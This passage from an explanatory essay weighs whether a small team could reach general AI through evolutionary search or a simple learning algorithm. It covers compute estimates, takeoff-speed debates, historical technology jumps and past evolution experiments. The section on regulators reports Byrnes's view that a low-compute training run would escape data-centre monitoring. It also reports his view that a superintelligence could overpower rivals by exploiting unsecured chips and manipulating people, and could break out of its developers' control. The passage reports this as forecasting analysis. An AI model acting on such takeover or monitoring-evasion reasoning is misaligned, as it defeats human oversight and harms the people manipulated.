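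Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. She put 65 per cent on three estimates for large neural networks, centred on values from 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. She used the evolution anchor mainly as a soft upper limit, reasoning that methods designed by people should search at least as well as natural selection. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky similarly defends the whole method as a way to set limits on the date, while accepting most of the weaknesses that critics have pointed out.

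### Why 10^41 may be too low or too high

Several critics think the computing needed could exceed the upper limit, because a programmer would also have to simulate the world in which the animals evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt report a calculation by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who used the video game Minecraft as an example of such a world. The game needs a computer of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Running one such world for 10^16 seconds would add only 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible beside 10^41 FLOP. But if each of Cotra's 10^21 animals needed its own world of that quality, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Simulating every atom would take at least 10^60 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom had already dismissed that extreme, since a copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve abstract reasoning.

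Evolving intelligence again could also take more computing power if evolution was lucky the first time, since a second run might not repeat the lucky steps. Another forecaster, Ege Erdil, estimated that this could add up to six orders of magnitude, or nothing if the important abilities appeared within the last ten million years. His estimate depends heavily on Robin Hanson's model of hard steps. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, where one inhabited planet in 10^1000 produces intelligence, six orders of magnitude would be far too few.

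Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, questioned whether computing power alone would be enough. Brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, and the wiring can change during an animal's life. Evolution therefore searched a much larger set of designs, and Lin thinks nobody yet knows how to specify that set. If she is right, a team could use 10^41 FLOP to search among ordinary networks and never try the kind of design that works.

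Erdil also approached the question through physics. He calculated how many operations the Sun's energy could have powered on Earth, allowed for the inefficiency of real systems, and arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation with the energy that human brains and bodies use and got between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. That is close to Cotra's figure, but it limits only how much computing animals could have done, and simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

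Other critics thought Cotra gave evolution too much weight. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3 per cent. Yudkowsky rejected the biological comparisons altogether because he expected a new kind of algorithm to make them irrelevant.

Cotra's report put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, and by 2022 she had moved her own forecast to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that "effective compute", computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas her model implied 3.6-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved much faster than she assumed. The earlier dates therefore give little support to the idea of re-running evolution. Alexander finds that the model's dates barely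 change if he removes the evolution anchor and the other outlying ones, and keeps only an estimate based on the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days.

### What a small team can buy

Suppose a team rents H100 chips at $2 an hour each. At the precision often used for training, an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-written program might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, or about 7 × 10^17 per dollar. Rental prices vary, and at $4 an hour a dollar would buy half as much.

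At $2 an hour, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but slightly less than the raw computation of one human upbringing. The $650 million that Recursive Superintelligence raised would buy about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the largest known training run used, if the company spent it all on one run. Large laboratories can spend far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

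The table applies the same price to Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, with each of the savings they thought possible.

| Saving over natural evolution | Computation still needed (FLOP) | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | $4 × 10^23 to $4 × 10^33 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^36 to 3 × 10^46 | $4 × 10^18 to $4 × 10^28 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^31 to 3 × 10^41 | $40 trillion to $4 × 10^23 |
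| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^26 | 4 cents to $400 million |

Without any gains in efficiency, the cheapest re-run of evolution would cost roughly four billion years of the world's economic output. A team with $1 million would need a search at least 18 orders of magnitude cheaper than nature's, and a team with $650 million would need one 15 orders of magnitude cheaper. The larger budget closes less than three orders of magnitude of the gap, so the rest has to come from a more efficient search.

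The three researchers could also divide their budget among candidates. If each candidate again has to learn for a month before anyone can score it, and runs at the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s, testing it takes 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP and costs about $3,600. With $1 million, they could test about 270 candidates once. With $650 million, they could take a population of ten thousand through 18 generations, which is very few for a search that starts from random networks.

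A lab or person trying to evolve general AI could test far more candidates if general intelligence needs much less computing power than a human brain seems to use. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card would be enough to run a general AI. If so, even one person could afford to run the finished system, and the hard part would be finding the design.

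## Arguments for and against a sudden jump by one team

If general AI can run on cheap hardware, a small team might build it by having the right idea. To pull far ahead, the team would need an idea that takes it most of the way to general AI, and rivals who are slow to copy it. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about both conditions in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts on the subject ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in ability).

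### Tools that improve tools

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, with tools that help to improve one another. It keeps its improvements to itself and uses them to build better tools, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Cycles of tools improving tools do drive progress, but he counted no more than three in history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

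Hanson could not recall any small team that had gained sudden power by improving its own tools. The closest case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was showing a thousand professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

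Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He cared about how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, which he called recursivity. A mouse helps an engineer work but leaves the engineer's mind as it was, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking uses the improvement in its next round of work. Yudkowsky believed this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He thought a project needs a few deep insights to start such a loop, which then produces the thousands of small ones.

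He has since compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each splitting atom sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction shrinks to about 0.005 per cent of its original strength after 10,000 rounds. If each sets off 1.001 others, the reaction becomes about 22,000 times as strong over the same number of rounds. The comparison shows how a tiny change in a design can have an enormous effect, but only measurement can show whether AI research is near such a threshold. The philosopher David Thorstad also doubts that self-improvement could sustain such growth for long.

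Hanson also wrote that one competitor's lead over the others grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again, but shrinks when rivals can see and copy each other's work. He thought early life had wiped out all its competitors, while the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely, mainly because information had begun to leak to rivals.

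A leading team's advantage depends on how fast ability grows and how quickly other teams can copy its work. Suppose two teams follow the same path, one of them three months behind. The leader is 19 per cent ahead if ability doubles every year, but about 8,000 times ahead if it doubles every week. A fast takeoff can therefore turn an ordinary lead into a breakout. But if the second team can copy everything within a day, the leader is only 10 per cent ahead even with weekly doubling.

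The essay *AGI continues default trends* supports Hanson's side. Aircraft and nuclear weapons improved abruptly because they rest on fairly simple principles of physics. The world economy and the power of computers have many parts, and neither has ever jumped like that. If an economy consists of a hundred equal parts and one of them grows tenfold, the total rises by only 9 per cent. This reasoning works for a better lathe or chip, but it would fail for a machine that could do the work of all hundred parts. The two sides dispute whether a small team could suddenly come to own such a machine.

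### Byrnes's case for a simple core

By 2025, most researchers no longer expected a sudden jump, but Byrnes defended the idea that year. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect large language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons far better and faster than people in nearly every field. He thinks language models will never get there, however much their developers add to them, and that someone will instead find a different kind of learning algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

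Byrnes takes the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as proof that such an algorithm exists. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards the whole as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. The plan for it has to fit into a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. A person can also learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours. Byrnes expects one AI design to be just as adaptable, so that neither people nor other AIs would need to tailor it to each industry.

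The cortex proves that some physical system can learn this way, but it is weaker evidence that the method is simple. Byrnes reports that researchers have dozens of theories of what the layers do, that the theories contradict one another, and that the simulations supporting some of them have no practical use. Decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced the algorithm. Byrnes accepts that finding it is hard, but he makes the unusual claim that very little work will remain once the algorithm starts to look promising.

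Byrnes bases this claim on how language models learn. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which quickly makes them useful but does little to help them go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammatical language. He thinks anything that could stop a brain-like AI from overtaking people would also stop it from becoming useful. Once it matched people, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it and let the copies share what they had learned.

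Byrnes attaches numbers to each step:

- **Computing power.** He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. A single card might take many months, so he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs less than $7,000.
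- **Research effort.** He expects 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive results and superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, has millions of person-years in the same gap.
- **Time.** The method would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in 0 to 2 years. At the low end, a single training run would cross the whole gap, perhaps within a week.
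- **Date.** He says that the new method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, which from 2025 means between 2030 and 2050, and adds that nobody really knows.

These are one researcher's guesses. His estimate of computing power rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and his estimate of a short research period follows mainly from his belief in a simple core. If the core has many parts or needs far more computation, the other numbers change too.

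Byrnes's scenario also involves a small team, but it doesn't require an evolutionary search or recursive self-improvement. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized AI doing AI research, because an AI good enough to do it well would already be good at almost everything else. In his view, self-improvement would only shorten the end of a takeoff that was already short.

The programmer John Carmack, best known for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, similarly said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022 that general AI would probably take tens of thousands of lines of code rather than millions, and that one person could conceivably write it. He may be right about the length, but a short program can take a long time to discover. One critic who replied to Byrnes said that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers still needed many years to develop today's models.

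### Two routes to a fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. The speed of progress is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. This relation has no agreed units and can't be used by itself to make predictions. Under it, progress can speed up either because people or machines put in more effort or because each gain gets easier. If effort and difficulty both double, the speed stays the same.

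According to Byrnes, people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think that difficulty is high and rising steeply, but that effort will rise even faster as AI takes over the research. Byrnes himself expects difficulty to drop once someone finds the right method, which would make takeoff fast even without extra effort. Hanson's position can be described in the same terms. He thinks that difficulty remains high because progress needs so many small insights, and that most of the effort comes from the rest of the economy, which no single project can match.

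Only a drop in the difficulty of the research clearly favours a small team. Fifteen people can do 30 person-years of research in two years. If reaching general AI takes a million person-years, the same team would need about 67,000 years, unless it had a vast number of AI systems doing research for it. Those systems would need chips, and the large laboratories have far more chips. A takeoff driven by increased research effort could still be sudden, but the developer that pulled ahead would probably already be large.

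### Weaker versions first

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the leading defender of gradual progress is now Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, and that this weaker AI will already have changed the world by then.

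He supported this with an economic argument. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Developers want useful systems, so they will sell every version that works. By the time the strongest version appears, its rivals will be nearly as strong and the economy will already be growing very fast.

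To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, while doubling at 3 per cent a year takes more than 23 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than any growth the world has known. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, compares his test with Bostrom's terms, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of Byrnes's range would be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

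The result of the test depends on how fast AI output grows. Suppose AI can replace human workers completely, people produce one unit a year, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI also produces one unit, because total output then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the total has risen from about one unit to two. With a little growth in human output, the four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins, which makes the takeoff slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces an eighth of a unit. Total output has barely grown in the previous four years, and the takeoff is fast. The test does not measure how many developers took part, so it cannot detect a breakout.

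In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, someone who appears to be Christiano, the leading gradualist, went through the case of tripling and raised his probability of a fast takeoff on Christiano's own test from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this online in September 2021, and *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises their positions. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, but he denied that having most of a technology must produce even a small part of its effect. For example, a year before Bitcoin, nobody was running a cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thought that regulation and habit would keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so output might grow at an ordinary rate until a superintelligence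 suddenly acted.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpret human evolution differently. Chimpanzee and human brains have much in common, but only humans build nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky takes this as proof that a small change to a mind can make it vastly more capable. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology, whereas developers will select AI for usefulness at every stage and will notice partial progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* includes the human case among the arguments for a jump. The human case shows that such a jump can happen, but it is weak evidence about whether AI developers would reach such capabilities late and all at once, since they can measure and sell abilities that evolution did not select for.

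### How often technologies have jumped

Gradualists often appeal to the history of technology, which AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined systematically. By its last major update in 2020, the project had completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from building heights to the strength of chess programs. For each trend, the researchers calculated how many years ahead of schedule each new record came. If a technology had been improving by two units a year, and a new device added 200 units five years after the last record, it delivered 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

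A study of 38 technological trends found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate, spread across 20 of the trends. Many came from short or noisy records, where one surprising data point is weak evidence of a real jump. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
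| Steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
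| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, a trend would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of one within the 25 years of Byrnes's forecast. But these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the trends' total progress. That share may be a better guide for a field that moves as fast as AI. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends where they expected to find jumps.

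Neither of the two AI trends in the set had a jump of even ten years. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where AlexNet, the neural network that won a famous contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two cases are too few to establish a rule. AI Impacts judged the default chance of a large jump to be quite low, and found the arguments that general AI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

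Some of the ten events show how steady progress can produce a sudden record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the record-holding liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once. General AI might work in a similar way. An AI that needs a person's help at one stage of every project cannot complete any project alone. Once it no longer needs that help, it can use its other abilities to complete whole projects. But anyone who followed aviation could see planes getting faster, and Grace notes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump in 1957. Byrnes, however, expects a jump in a field that few people are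 watching.

The ten events give less support to the idea that a small team could suddenly pull far ahead. The first nuclear weapons came from a government project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Two airmen made the first non-stop Atlantic flight, but they used a modified bomber and were racing several other crews for a newspaper's prize. Cyrus Field is the best example of one person's influence. He kept raising money for the Atlantic telegraph after repeated failures and may have brought it forward by years, though his first working cable lasted about a month. No small group in these cases made a sudden advance alone and then used it to outgrow everyone else.

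### Byrnes's challenge to the gradualists

Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that someone could have made years before. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a $1 million prize, which may turn out to have a short proof.

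These examples are not equally strong. The suitcase example differs from AI because no industry was spending billions of dollars a year on better suitcases, as AI companies do on better AI. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* includes a dispute over the nuclear case. One side thinks people attribute the suddenness of the bomb too much to the physics and forget the long work of producing uranium and plutonium. The other side thinks this argument explains away a real jump. The examples do establish that a simple idea can go undiscovered for years even though many people would benefit from it, but not that its discoverer can keep the advantage, since anyone who sees a suitcase with wheels can make another.

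Byrnes then asks the gradualists what would make the new method improve slowly. The obstacle would have to let the method do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one. He adds that about 100,000 papers already describe the brain in minute detail, so developers who got stuck could look up the missing tricks once they understood the general plan.

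Commenters on his post suggested two obstacles. First, the earliest working version of a brain-like algorithm might need a thousand times the computation of a human upbringing, and researchers might take years to reduce that. At the earlier raw figure of 10^24 FLOP for an upbringing, this version would need 10^27 FLOP and cost about $1.4 billion. Only a large laboratory could afford it, and the commenter expected one to use it for AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Second, a large laboratory could combine the new method with language models and imitation of human text, which would make the change more gradual still.

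A small team would stay ahead only if it kept its idea secret or if the first version was already efficient. If the idea is public, whoever has the most chips can use it while it still needs a lot of computing power. Byrnes himself says that the researchers most likely to find such an idea publish their work freely.

The commenter's evidence from the board game Go is less damaging to Byrnes's scenario. He estimated that an AlphaZero-like program needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to play far above the best human as it does to reach a skilled human level. If the first run costs $7,000, as Byrnes supposes, the larger one would cost about $200,000 to $2 million, which a small company could pay. The extra computation would be an obstacle only if human-level AI were already expensive.

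The other suggested obstacle was the number of ideas required. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears. The brain may therefore combine something like twenty separate inventions, and an AI with only half of them might be as capable as an unskilled worker, or be extremely expensive to run. Another commenter replied that engineers do not have to follow evolution's order. A copy of a modern steam engine, built piece by piece, may do nothing until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that an AI without essential parts would not look impressive compared with language models, so it would still become impressive only when it was almost complete.

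The gradualists have named obstacles but cannot show how long they would last, and Byrnes has not shown that they would vanish quickly. In July 2026, he added a note on the popular view that language models have improved through a long series of algorithmic advances. He thinks this view is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, the advances depend on the models' heavy use of data and computation, which brain-like AI would not share. This answer again relies on his claim that the new method will need little computation.

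### What regulators could see

If Byrnes is right about computing power, governments that monitor large data centres would miss the decisive training run. Ten H100s running for two weeks perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 2,000 times as much. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of people and organisations worldwide could train a superintelligence once they knew the method. He thinks that knowing where the big data centres are and what they run would help governments only slightly.

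Monitoring the research would also be hard, because it would consist of experiments with toy models and papers that anyone can read. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to restrict such work that the idea is hardly worth discussing. If the developers publish, many others can repeat their work within weeks, but if they keep it secret, nobody outside can check what they are doing. He can imagine a deliberate slowdown only if a single group has a long lead, guards its algorithm well and uses that time for careful tests. He expects that to gain months at best.

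He also expects that the first superintelligence could overpower or outbid all its competitors. It could exploit unsecured chips, profitable trades that nobody has made and people whom nobody has warned against manipulation. He thinks a few years of weaker AI would not use up these opportunities, because a much stronger AI would find new ones. If he is right, a lead of weeks might be enough for a breakout even after the idea had begun to spread. But the AI itself might break out, rather than the team that trained it.

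If the gradualists are right, monitoring data centres would be much more useful. The first powerful version of a new method would use computing power inefficiently, so it would run on a large cluster that inspectors could find. Such monitoring could not rule out Byrnes's scenario, but it would cover the route to general AI that favours the biggest developers.

Some observations would help decide between the camps. Byrnes would be wrong about language models if they founded and ran a billion-dollar company without human help, his own example of something they will never do. He would be wrong that the last stretch is short if a brain-like method did valuable work that language models could not do, but then took many years and thousands of researchers to go further. The gradualists' case would be much weaker if an obscure method overtook language models at many tasks within a few months, on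 hardware that a university department could buy. It would be weaker still if the large laboratories then used more chips to try to get the same results from earlier versions of the method, and failed.

Economic growth is a less dependable sign. A four-year doubling of world output would support Christiano, but ordinary growth would not refute him until a sudden takeoff had already begun. Byrnes also expects ordinary growth until shortly before general AI arrives, and growth would look the same if general AI were still fifty years away. Researchers could provide more useful evidence by testing new learning algorithms at several sizes and publishing how much computation each needs for the same result. A sharp fall in that amount would reveal a low-computation route to general AI before it affected the economy, if the people who found it were willing to report it.

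## Experiments with evolution from scratch

Programmers have tried to make evolution work on computers since the early 1950s. For most of that time they had no language models, so they relied on random changes, much as the three researchers in the story do. Their results give some idea of how far the method can go and what tends to stop it.

### Evolving computer programs

In genetic programming, each candidate is a piece of code. John Koza, who established the field in the 1990s, wrote in 1994 that natural selection could program computers. His group's searches lasted 3.4 days on average, but in 2010 he reported one that ran for 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 nodes and produced two inventions he described as patentable.

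Yampolskiy, who quotes these figures in his 2018 survey, was unimpressed. Koza had linked his increasingly intricate results to faster computers, and Yampolskiy took this to mean that the field advanced mainly by searching more of the possible solutions, as a random search would. That seems to undervalue the inventions, since a useful design is useful however someone found it. But he was right that the results were optimised answers to particular problems, and that none was a program that could solve other problems.

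He was harsher about AI Programmer, which its makers, Becker and Gottschlich, claimed could generate complete programs. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and the code ended in random characters with unmatched brackets. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations, over a thousand times as many for a text eight and a half times as long.

The search did better than brute force, although Yampolskiy thought "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a fairer title for the work. There are about 2 × 10^24 strings of 17 letters and spaces, and even with a million candidates in each generation, the program would have tested only about 6 × 10^12. It must have given candidates credit for getting closer to the sentence, which a program can do only if somebody has already supplied the finished sentence.

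To judge the whole field, Yampolskiy counted software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. He did not use length as a measure, because a long program can be mere repetition. The search could use existing libraries, but it could not start from an earlier version of the program or receive human help. An hour's work is a low bar for a method that is supposed to produce general AI, but he found no evolved program that met it. One review he cites had found none with more than two nested loops, and attributed this to recombination, which moves code into places where it no longer makes sense.

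Random edits usually break code, so some researchers now have a language model write the edits. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one example. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) lists this approach among the popular ways to combine evolution with language models.

### Digital organisms

In artificial life experiments, programs compete to reproduce instead of being scored by an outside judge. In Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray described in 1991, short programs copy themselves inside a computer's memory and compete for processor time. Copying errors introduce mutations, and programs that are good at copying themselves become more common. Tierra evolved parasites that stole processor time from other programs to reproduce, including some that could reproduce only in cooperating groups. Avida, a later system, also gives extra processor time to programs that perform arithmetic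 or logic tasks.

Both systems produced a wide variety of organisms at first and then ran out of novelty. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish analyzed one Tierra run of six billion instructions. He allocated processor time in proportion to length so that longer organisms were not penalized, and they grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526. Because an organism can grow by adding junk, he also estimated how many of its instructions affected the way it interacted with others. About 70 of the original organism's 80 instructions did, compared with about 34 of the 397 in an organism that appeared more than halfway through the run. He acknowledged that the run was not especially long and that useful code might take more time to build up in the junk.

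The usual explanation is that the organisms quickly exhaust a simple environment. Complexity did increase when Avida's developers gave them a series of tasks. In a 2003 study, Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded 50 populations for simple logic tasks as well as a difficult one, and 23 evolved the difficult one. None did among 50 other populations rewarded for the difficult task alone. These two reward schemes correspond to the graded and all-or-nothing scores discussed earlier, applied here to self-copying programs. But the experimenters had to write the list of tasks, and the organisms gained nothing by going beyond it.

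Ray looked to the Internet for a richer environment. He ran a version of Tierra across a network, hoping for something like the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animals appeared in a geologically short time. According to Standish, Ray's team got organisms to stay multicellular despite mutation, but saw no growth in complexity.

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argued that variation, inheritance and selection are not enough to keep novelty coming. He proposed five requirements:

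1. Individuals must be robust enough to survive and reproduce.
2. Their world must allow a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions.
3. Parents must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Mutations must often lead from one workable organism to another.
5. Something must keep pushing the population to change, such as rivals that are also evolving.

The requirements can conflict. Tierra makes its organisms robust by preventing them from overwriting each other's memory. Core War, an earlier system, had no such rule, so programs could destroy one another, which prevented long evolution. But the rule also isolates the organisms, so they have fewer ways to interact and put less pressure on each other to change. Taylor claimed that his five requirements were sufficient as well as necessary. Testing that would require building a system that meets all five.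 In 2015 he knew of no artificial world so interesting that its owner would refuse to switch it off.

Six years later Kenneth Stanley, who then led OpenAI's work on open-endedness, still considered the property largely absent from machine learning. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, summarise his talk. In one of his simulations, mazes evolved alongside the agents that solved them. An agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it. Stanley also limited how many agents could qualify through the same maze, so they could not all rely on the easiest one. Mazes and agents kept growing more complex and varied, but Stanley admitted that the simulation still produced only mazes and agents that solved them.

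### One man's artificial brain

The CAM-Brain project is the closest historical case to the story of a lone inventor with an evolutionary algorithm. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher, headed the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, his 1997 seminar abstract, promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. His group had already made circuits with 10 million neurons, and he expected to finish on time. Two years later, his *ATR's Artificial Brain Project* described the billion neurons as the "original aim".

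He did get powerful hardware, the CAM-Brain Machine, which used chips that can rewire themselves to grow small neural networks and test them at electronic speed. According to de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, it could run a brain of 40 million neurons, 4 per cent of the original aim, and evolved a module in about a second. In that second it grew and tested tens of thousands of circuits, each with about 1,000 neurons.

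The project ended soon afterwards. In a mailing list message titled *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Broderick (2002) passed on de Garis's own account, which said the project had "died". There were four machines by then, and de Garis put their capacity at 64,000 modules and nearly 100 million neurons, although 64,000 modules of 1,000 neurons make only 64 million. All these numbers measure the machines' capacity and speed, not what a brain built on them could do.

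De Garis and colleagues explain that people had to specify the function of every module and how the modules fitted together. This was a bigger obstacle than speed. At one second each, the machine could have evolved 32,000 modules, the limit given in 2000, in about nine hours. If each specification took an hour to write and check, one person would need about 16 working years to specify them all, and someone would first have to know which 32,000 functions make up a mind.

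De Garis also had more help than the lone inventor in the story. He had a team, the support of an institute, collaborators in six countries, and an outside company, Genobyte, working on the hardware.

### Letting the search set its own problems

Clune's AI-generating algorithms would use search to specify the design of a learning system. He based his hopes partly on the history of computer vision. For decades, researchers wrote rules by hand for finding edges and textures in images. Around 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let neural networks learn the whole task, and the learned systems performed better. He expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems. This precedent is encouraging for automatic search in general, but less so for evolution, because those networks were trained with gradient methods.

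By 2019, progress on the three parts of Clune's proposal was uneven. The first part was network structure, where automatic searches had beaten human designs on two standard image-recognition tests. The second was the learning rule, where researchers had trained networks that learned new tasks by themselves, though mostly simple ones. One of his own systems learned 600 small tasks in a row without the severe forgetting that neural networks usually show.

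In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google took up the second part with AutoML-Zero. Their search began with empty programs and filled them with basic mathematical operations through random mutation. It scored each program on how well it learned small image-recognition tasks. The search rediscovered simple neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method of training them, which works backwards through a network to calculate how each of its numbers affects the error. Evolution had produced a way to learn, but the techniques were largely already known, and the researchers had chosen the operations, the tasks and a framework with separate places for setting up, predicting and learning.

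For the third part, inventing the worlds, Clune's example is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, in which obstacle courses and the simulated robots that cross them develop together. It works as follows:

1. POET trains a robot on an easy course.
2. When the robot does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly.
3. It tries the existing robots on the new course and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any.
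4. It gives a surviving course a copy of the robot that did best there, and trains that copy further. Training on the old courses continues.

Robots could also move between courses. A robot often got stuck with a poor way of walking until one that had learned on another course replaced it and went on to do much better. POET therefore gave partial credit without anyone writing out the lessons in advance.

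Its courses, however, could vary only in the roughness of the ground, the width of the gaps and the height of the tree stumps. However long it ran, it could never have produced a door, a game of chess or a mathematics problem. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) argues that all fixed simulators have this limit, because agents can learn only what lies within the domain the simulator's designers built.

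Clune proposed letting a neural network generate the worlds, since it could in principle produce any kind of data. In an early test, such a network generated strange, unreadable images. Another network learned to recognise handwritten digits from them four times faster than from real images. But the generated images were scored against a fixed goal, recognising digits, and open-ended invention has no such goal.

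### Evolution strategies

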